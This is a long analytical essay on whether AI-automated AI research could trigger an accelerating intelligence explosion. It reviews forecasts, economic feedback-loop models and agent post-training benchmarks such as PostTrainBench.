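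The second half of the argument is about what happens next, and the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes it at length. As Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reports, Cotra starts from the observation that about a year's worth of AI progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to roughly doubling the pace. At the new pace, another year's worth takes only six months. If that doubles the pace again, the next doubling takes three months and the one after that takes six weeks. The total is

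$$6+3+1.5+0.75+\dots=12\text{ months}$$

so in theory capabilities become infinite within a year. In reality, progress would stop at some limit on how efficient software can be, but Cotra expects that limit to be very far away.

Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and the result is sensitive to where the series starts. METR found that progress had been about twice as fast over the whole twelve months to October 2026. That much progress would have taken about two years at the old rate. If the first doubling of speed required that much progress, the next takes twelve months instead of six, and the series adds up to two years. That is still a fast takeoff, but it would leave twice as long to prepare.

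The argument also assumes that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. Suppose the first doubling took one year's worth, as Cotra estimates, and each later one takes twice as much as the last. The pace then keeps doubling every twelve months. Two years from now, progress is eight times as fast as it was before AI began to help, but the pace never becomes infinite. If each doubling takes three times as much progress as the last, the doublings get further apart. We can't tell from the recent acceleration which of these is right, because it covers only about one doubling.

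A 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compares how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the number of human researchers has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. In the report's model, this means the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so once AI could fully automate its own development, it might produce dramatically better AI within months on a fixed amount of compute. The report also treats that fixed compute as one of two major obstacles.

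People who follow this debate closely still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. Häggström also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. In a podcast later in November, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their main disagreement as the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, which is high for someone whose median date for full automation is 2040.

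### Will data run out?

Cotra's argument is about the speed of AI research, but an AI that is brilliant at AI research might still be bad at law or running a factory. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection to the November forecasts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely agreed with METR's findings at first, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often expect the step from a SAR to a TED-AI to be delayed until there is data from the rest of the economy.

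Forethought gives the most developed reply. It grants that current AI would need an enormous number of examples to learn every job. But an AI that is superhuman at AI research could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and companies could then collect enough data in a few months. Such a method would probably work outside the data centre, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's learning method produced expert play in both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go.

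AI research itself could still run short of data. Forethought argues that the quantity of data shouldn't be a serious problem, because better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have so far improved it largely by drawing on existing human knowledge, such as by paying experts for demonstrations or building training tasks from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself. New techniques also lack the millions of tutorials and code samples from which today's models learned the current ones. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

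Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because it thinks they make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive generations would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, with the halving continuing from there. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The whole series then takes three years instead of two, but each generation still takes half as long as the one before.

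This argument works only if the handicap stays constant. If creating better examples gets harder the further AI moves beyond human ability, the handicap could grow as quickly as the steps would otherwise shrink. Forethought has some reason to think this won't happen, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But a mathematical answer is much easier to check than a choice of research programme.

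Forethought is less confident about the period before AI matches people at AI research. It calls data bottlenecks plausible at that stage, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on good research taste. This is close to Lambert's view, and Forethought's argument mostly concerns what happens after AI has overcome the obstacle he considers most important.

It also names a problem that "could very plausibly block" a software-driven intelligence explosion. Some new methods help only in very large training runs. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the case for self-sustaining acceleration is much weaker. Forethought classes this as a shortage of compute, not data. Davidson (2026) later argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is probably small, given how AI companies are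 likely to measure their progress. This argument depends on a guess about the companies' internal methods, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

### How good are these forecasters?

The AI 2027 scenario made enough specific predictions for its authors to check them. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. New data had raised that estimate to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

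The average combines some very different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. AI's effect on the speed of software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 effect.

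That last measure matters most for a takeoff, and by November the group thought it was five months ahead of schedule. Some of this change must be due to how fast AI improved in 2026. But the change also shows how uncertain the measurements are, since the February result came largely from revising an estimate of the past.

The group has changed its forecasts in both directions. The December 2025 model moved them later, mostly because of better modelling and much less because of new evidence. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts for an Automated Coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, after coding progressed faster than it had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In the November update, all of them expected the more advanced SAR in 2027.

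The group deserves credit for publishing these changes and looking for its own mistakes, but forecasts that move by several years within twelve months can't be very precise. In December the group had corrected its old model, which exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. The November evidence suggests that the group overcorrected.

Most other forecasters did worse over this period and usually expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

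*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is much less favourable to AI 2027. The forecast implied that AI would by now complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have found it can complete in their own internal work, at an 80% success rate. Some of this gap comes from comparing a benchmark trend with messier everyday research. But AI has to automate everyday research for the self-improvement loop to close, so the gap still matters.

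Kokotajlo also made forecasts in an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, its technical predictions held up well, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. This record is a reason to take the group's forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but it is a weaker guide to whether companies and governments will let AI research run as fast as it can.

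## When a feedback loop with losses still accelerates

Lambert and the AI Futures Project both accept that AI speeds up AI research and that each cycle of the feedback loop loses some of the gain. They disagree about whether enough of the gain remains for progress to keep accelerating. Economists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because long-run economic growth depends on whether old discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find.

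Cunningham and eight other economists studied this question for AI in September 2026. They worked out what would have to be true for AI progress to accelerate by itself, then used the limited public data to estimate whether it was true yet.

### Ideas get harder to find

Their starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. With algorithmic efficiency as the technology, its simplest form is

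$$\dot{A}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the current level of algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it rises, and $L$ is the number of researchers. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

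Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, the researchers add twice as much to it each year as they did at the start. But they are adding to a total four times as large, so the percentage growth rate has halved. A laboratory has to keep hiring to hold that rate steady. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI researchers have also used up some of the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a laboratory can do only once.

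The useful quantity here is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. In the Jones equation, a 1% rise in $A$ changes $\dot{A}$ by $(1-\beta)$%. There are three possibilities if all outside inputs stay fixed:

- If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Progress continues but is slower than exponential.
- If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential.
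- If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. This is self-sustaining acceleration.

Without help from AI, the elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries, and studies of past progress in software and AI also put it below 1.

### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, $C$, to the equation. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. A rise in efficiency can therefore affect further progress in two ways.

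Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. The direct effect on $\dot{A}$ is the one in the Jones equation, with elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$. The rise also increases capability by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$%, and each 1% of extra capability increases $\dot{A}$ by $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$%. The two links of this core loop multiply, and the total is the sum of both routes. Progress accelerates by itself if

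$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

If the self-feedback elasticity is 0.5 and the two links in the core loop have elasticities of 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 1.06. This is above 1, so progress accelerates, even though a 1% improvement in any single link's input improves its output by less than 1%. If the last link weakens from 0.7 to 0.6, the total drops to 0.98 and progress no longer accelerates.

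Lambert can be right about every source of friction on his list and still be wrong about the conclusion, because losses at each link don't prevent acceleration unless they bring the total below 1. For the same reason, his opponents have to show both that the loop exists and that the total doesn't fall below 1.

The kind of loss also matters. Suppose slow approvals halve the rate of progress at every level of capability. The right-hand side of the Jones equation is then half as large, but its exponents are the same, so a loop that would have accelerated still does, only more slowly. A friction can stop the acceleration only if it slows progress more as models improve. The reliance on human research taste that worries Lambert could be such a friction, because the faster agents do everything else, the larger the share of time spent waiting for people to decide.

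Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes the loss an explicit part of the condition:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain $a$ is how much a capability improvement could raise the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. The hardness $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with an epidemic, small improvements multiply if the reproduction number $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. If $a$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2, the loop can lose almost a third of every gain and still amplify itself.

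In Burtsev's model, putting more money or people into research speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$, so rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is amplifying itself. A loop may also start amplifying itself before anyone can see it in the results. Several laboratories that learn enough from one another can accelerate together, even if each one's own loop is too weak to accelerate alone.

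A feedback loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. In one of Burtsev's simulations, superintelligence arrives after 96 years without feedback and after 74 years with feedback that never reaches the threshold. He chose the settings for illustration, so the dates mean little. But the simulation shows that it is mathematically possible for AI assistance to be important without causing runaway growth, as Lambert argues.

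### The 15% threshold

To apply their condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute into a single quantity called research effort, $R$. They subtract the self-feedback elasticity from both sides of the condition and divide by what remains on the right. This gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A}\;>\;1$$

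The first term, the return to research, measures whether extra effort makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When efficiency grows steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is $\ln 3/\ln 3=1$.

The last term is how strongly capability responds to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and find that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which is an elasticity of about 6.5 in the formula's units. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because it also doubles effective compute.

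Nobody has a good estimate of the middle term, which is how much research effort increases when AI gets one ECI point better. But the other two show how large it has to be:

$$\varepsilon_{R,C}>\frac{1}{1\times 6.5}\approx 0.15$$

Each ECI point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Suppose a laboratory gains a point through better methods alone. Its algorithmic efficiency is now about 15% higher, and the next improvements are harder to find. With a return of 1, it needs 15% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If the better model adds more than that, the next point comes sooner.

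Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. So Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive, which is a large gain to expect from a small upgrade.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a longer period. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. If research productivity really did go from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, it grew by

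$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

or about 9% per point. (These percentages are continuously compounded. As an ordinary percentage, the threshold is nearly 17%.) Nine is well short of 15, and the economists think that even the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress was not in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the loop was getting stronger.

### What a twelvefold uplift would mean

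The 9% is an average over a period that began with AI being of doubtful use to engineers and ended with it writing most of their code. If the uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the figure for the last four points would be $\ln 2/4$, or about 17%, which is above the threshold. We can't tell from the two endpoints whether this happened.

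Later surveys could therefore change the answer quickly. Suppose that Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift the next time they answered the question. The rise from 4 to 12 is a tripling, and it exceeds the threshold if the models gained $n$ points in the meantime and

$$\frac{\ln(12/4)}{n}>\frac{1}{6.5}\quad\text{so that}\quad n<7.1$$

If it took five points, research productivity grew by about 22% per point, and AI progress would be accelerating by itself. If it took ten, productivity grew by only 11% per point.

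But this overstates the increase in research effort, because experiments also need compute, and tripling the speed of the staff doesn't triple the supply of chips. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a tripled uplift raises effort by only about 1.7 times, and the models must have gained fewer than 3.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would lower the limit to 2.4 points. The same correction reduces the original 9% to about 3%.

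The calculation also works only if staff understand the question the same way in both surveys, and it isn't obvious how they understood it the first time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward interpretation of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now. Many people may instead be thinking of how quickly they finish a task. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

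### Why these sums are fragile

The threshold of 15% is no firmer than the 9%. It depends on the return to research, which depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published estimates of that speed differ widely. This is what happens to the threshold if research effort triples every year and everything else in the calculation stays the same:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
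|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues mention all four of these rates. If the tenfold estimate is right, then 9% per point was already enough.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. The threefold figure leaves out the compute companies use to run research agents. If that compute has grown much faster and is now a large part of the budget, research effort has grown more than threefold and the true return is lower than 1.

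Another way to estimate the middle term gives a much smaller answer. Studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the agents. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the effect of those extra copies on research effort is proportional to the share of the research budget spent on running agents. With a share of 20%, one ECI point adds only 3–6% to research effort. To reach the threshold, agents would have to take up at least half of the budget. But these studies are out of date and used different tasks and models.

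The fourfold uplift and the 16 points describe different models. Staff gave the fourfold figure when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead. The formula for the return to research also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate, which it wouldn't if the feedback became strong. Two of the economists work at METR, where they later described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

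So the calculation counts against the claim that a fourfold uplift proves a takeoff has begun, but it doesn't show that Lambert is right. It is most useful for showing the need to measure how much more research a laboratory gets done each time its models improve by a fixed amount.

### Can a thousand students replace one great researcher?

The Jones equation treats a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some number of weak ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

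Tadepalli therefore splits the loop into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Each has its own return, and both have to be above 1 because neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, agents finish their own tasks faster and faster but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

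The efficiency return is the easier one to estimate. In Tadepalli's main estimates, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while the number of laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. Other published estimates of the return to software research range from about 0.8 to 4.

Capability is harder to measure, because outsiders have no list of every task in AI research that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Long tasks take up a limited share of researchers' time. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45.

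Both returns are above 1, but one only slightly. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in only 7% the reverse happened. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

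Tadepalli's result seems more favourable to a takeoff than the 15% and 9% figures, but the two calculations cover different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop was strong enough in 2026, while Tadepalli estimates whether it will be in the long run, as the share of research that needs people shrinks towards zero. Both could easily be right, in which case the loop is too weak today but could plausibly become strong enough later.

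The capability estimate is the weaker half of the calculation. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days for time horizons. If each doubling removes 60% of the work that still needs people, five doublings would remove about 99% of it in less than two years. The projection assumes that length is what makes a research task hard for AI. Deciding which experiment to run next may take an expert only ten minutes, but Lambert expects such decisions to stay with people. If he is right, the human share could stop shrinking while time horizons keep doubling. The model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute, either of which might hold back a loop that passes both of Tadepalli's tests.

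### Revenue and chips

So far we have assumed that compute is fixed, but better models bring in more revenue, which companies spend on more chips and data to build even better models. This economic loop adds to the total feedback, so progress can accelerate even if the core loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

On this rough calibration, a 9% gain per ECI point gives the core loop a strength of $1\times0.09\times6.5$, or a little under 0.6, so the economic channels would have to supply slightly more than 0.4. Training compute has the same elasticity of 6.5, so spending on larger training runs would be enough by itself if each ECI point increased a company's revenue by about 7% and its purchases of compute rose in proportion.

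That is a modest requirement. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which would be more than enough if better models caused all of the growth. But some of it comes from new customers who would have adopted AI even with last year's models. Investors also pay for much of the compute, so spending depends on their expectations as well as on revenue. And once a company makes up a large part of the chip market, buying more chips drives up the price.

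The loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Data centres also take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Economic feedback can therefore be powerful over several years but contribute little to a takeoff in months.

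Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed the general theory behind this part of the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They treat the economy as a network of research sectors, such as software and chip design, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

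A small example shows why the combination matters. Take two sectors, each with an elasticity of 0.8 to its own level of technology and 0.3 to the other's. On its own, each falls short of 1 and slows down. If both advance together, each has a total elasticity of 1.1 and they accelerate. (With many unequal sectors, the equivalent of this total is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that lists all the elasticities.)

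Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the simulation produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. This is consistent with the finding that the loop was too weak in September 2026, because the simulation starts from full automation of software research. Much of Lambert's disagreement is about whether AI can get that far.

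"Singularity" here means that the equation gives an infinite value at a finite date. Acceleration doesn't always lead to one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example $\dot{A}=A\log A$. The growth rate keeps rising, so progress is faster than any exponential, but $A$ is finite at every date. The elasticity is always above 1 but falls towards it. Most economic models use a constant exponent, which rules out this possibility.

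Forethought gives a probability of about 50% that feedback through software alone would sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that helps produce more chips. The order makes sense, since a company can build a second chip factory without a new idea. But the loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete.

### Growth spurts

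A loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model development much more than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts".

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half on one process and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. When AI halves the compute that the second process needs, the total falls to 75 and the laboratory's overall efficiency rises by a third. The next halving brings the total to 62.5, a gain of 20%, and the one after that brings a gain of 11%. AI still doubles the efficiency of the second process each time, but the total can never fall below 50, so each doubling adds less to overall efficiency and eventually adds almost nothing.

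Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program uses 50% of what a chip can theoretically do, better engineering can at most double its efficiency. Lambert's October forecast for GPU efficiency follows this pattern.

The economists expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as in making inference faster, and less in designing new network architectures. A spurt would then end unless AI also learned to improve the part that was limiting progress. If AI or people improved that part, another spurt could follow. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, $\mathcal{R}$ falls below 1 as a set of methods approaches its limits, and a major new idea can raise it again.

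The beginning of a growth spurt would produce the same measurements as the beginning of a takeoff, which is a problem for Cotra's argument that a recent doubling in the pace of progress will lead to further doublings. To tell a spurt from a takeoff, a laboratory would need to know which parts of its development process had improved and how much further each could improve.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

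AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. The core loop needs only the capabilities that help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow, as distinct from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy.

Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even if broad capabilities don't. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, enough of each efficiency gain must continue to reach them. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so that each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes its growth rate 0.2% higher. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.1% over the same 1% rise, they also accelerate, but more slowly than efficiency. If it weakens by 0.3%, their growth slows while the laboratory's own measures of efficiency improve at an increasing rate.

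Such a gap is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and a shortage of data in other fields could hold back broad capabilities without affecting the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to mathematics, software and other work where answers are easy to check, so even a narrow acceleration could have large effects.

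Self-improvement might not stay narrow. An AI system that is only trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after release. Either discovery would quickly make it more useful in other kinds of work. Lambert doubts that hill-climbing on benchmarks will produce such discoveries.

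## Whether gains on measurable tasks produce better general models

As part of his first friction, Lambert doubts that hill-climbing will produce much better models. He thinks agents are good at raising a single score, but that this skill is too narrow. This is one of his easier claims to test, since anyone can give an agent a score to raise and see what it does.

### How an automated research loop works

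Karpathy's autoresearch, which Lambert mentions in his March essay, is small enough to describe in full. A person writes instructions in a plain text file. An agent follows them by editing a second file, which contains the code for training a small language model. As Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes, the agent then repeats a short routine all night without help:

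1. It changes something in the training code, such as the shape of the network.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the model's error on text kept out of the training data.
4. It keeps the change if the error has fallen, undoes it if not, and starts again.

This comes to about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. The agent can't change how the data loads, install new software or edit the evaluation, according to techntrek (2026), so it can't lower the error by making the test easier.

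The error measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model lacks about each byte of new text. Models split text into fragments of different lengths, and longer fragments are harder to predict, so comparing error per fragment would be misleading. Suppose one model uses fragments of 4 bytes with an error of 4 bits each, and another uses fragments of 5 bytes with an error of 4.5 bits each. The second model's error is higher per fragment but lower per byte (0.9 bits versus 1).

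Karpathy left the agent running for about 48 hours on a 12-layer model. According to VibeCodeHQ, it found about 20 changes that lowered the error, and all of them also helped a 24-layer model. The result on the larger model is more important because changes that only looked good by luck wouldn't keep working there. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and the measurements are noisy, the best of them will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average through luck alone.

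But a 24-layer model is still tiny by the standards of a frontier laboratory, and the five-minute limit means the agent will discard a change that slows training at first but helps after a week.

### AutoML, an earlier attempt

Lambert uses AutoML as a historical comparison for this kind of research. One of its main methods, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results of the combinations of settings already tried and uses it to choose which to try next. If a researcher lists five settings with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the search can often find a good one after trying a small fraction of them.

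Autoresearch has the same basic limit, since a person chooses the number to improve. But an agent isn't confined to a list and can work out why something failed.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to train a small model to program. The first training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. An AutoML search would have recorded a failed trial and moved on to the next, but the agent cut the data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000, found a missing configuration file and trained again. By the end, the small model's score had risen from 0% to 37%.

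Lambert complained that AutoML never changed his job. But he writes in the same essay that researchers' jobs are "literally changing" because of AI, so his comparison of current AI to AutoML fails by his own test. His narrower claim, that AI won't replace the best researchers soon, therefore needs other support.

### Why a better score can leave a model no more useful

Pretraining loss is an average over all the test text, most of which is routine. Suppose that 90% of a model's total loss comes from routine text and 10% from passages that require reasoning. Cutting the loss on routine text by 2% lowers the total by 1.8%, while cutting the loss on reasoning passages by 10% lowers it by only 1%, though users would probably care much more about the second change. An agent that judges changes only by total loss will choose the first.

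A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Before post-training, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B scores 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which random guessing would score 25%. Rank and colleagues explain that such models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, even when they have the knowledge.

The same gap exists in programming. SWE-bench's tests check whether a change fixes a bug, but not whether anyone would want to maintain the code. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed these tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

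Post-training is harder again, because a general model has to do many things well at once. Imagine that a laboratory tracks ten abilities, and that each change to the training recipe is equally likely to help or harm each one, independently of the others. The chance that a change harms none of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

An agent watching only one ability would keep half of all changes, and nearly all of those would make the model worse at something else. (Real abilities tend to rise and fall together to some extent, so the true odds are better than this.)

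Combining the ten measures into one score for the agent to raise would require a person to decide how much writing quality to give up for a one-point gain in mathematics, and the score would still omit whatever nobody has measured. Lambert thinks that models have largely stopped improving at writing because people want different things from it. He predicts in the Interconnects essay that they will also stop improving at research, because "the search space and optimization target is too wide."

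However, laboratories avoid part of this problem by combining specialist models, as in the 2026 recipe on Lambert's Cornell slides. An agent that can raise only one score at a time could still help improve each specialist, so only the combining step would require judgement about all the capabilities at once.

### What happened on PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model (one that has had no post-training), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agent gets no starter code or training data and can use almost any method, but it can't train on the test questions or submit a different model. Each agent faces 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (using software tools in the correct format), health advice and creative writing.

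The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training adds fewer points. Official models gain 83.5 points on function calling and 27.7 on GPQA, so one point on GPQA counts about three times as much as one point on function calling.

| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no training | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
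| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, using Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1% |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The last three agent scores come from August 2026, when Import AI reported that Intology had raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points using Locus, its software for running a model as a researcher. Agents had therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between base models and official ones in under a year.

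The early part of that increase was easier than it looks. Showing a base model a few worked examples, without any training, raises its score by 10.6 points, while Opus 4.6 gained only 15.7. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. To go further, an agent probably has to use reinforcement learning, have a stronger model teach the weaker one, or invent a new method. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. Lambert's claim that the last 1–3% of performance is over 90% of the challenge is an extreme example.

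More recent results are still very uneven. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, includes scores for several agents that post-trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3:

| Benchmark | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 |
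| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Overall | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol fits Lambert's description well. It beat the official model at function calling, where a program can check the answer exactly, and did badly at writing. The other agents fit it less well. Opus 4.8 came much closer on writing, and two of the three agents beat the official model at health advice, which also has no single right answer. All three fell short in competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Agents' performance clearly depends on more than whether a program can check the answer.

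The comparison with official models is also biased in the agents' favour, because an agent can produce a separate model for each benchmark, while the official model has to take all seven tests and do everything else its users want. On the function-calling test, for example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that a model trained for ten hours on one benchmark becomes less general, but PostTrainBench doesn't measure how much generality it loses.

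The same problem affects the best result so far. Locus scored 51.6% on PostTrainBench+, a variant Intology built with a much larger compute budget, using more than 4,000 H100 hours. Intology says its models "collectively surpass" the official version of Qwen3-1.7B. This means a set of specialists beat one generalist, so the agents haven't yet done the part of post-training that Lambert considers hardest. A fairer test would require an agent to submit one model for all seven benchmarks, plus some that it hadn't seen.

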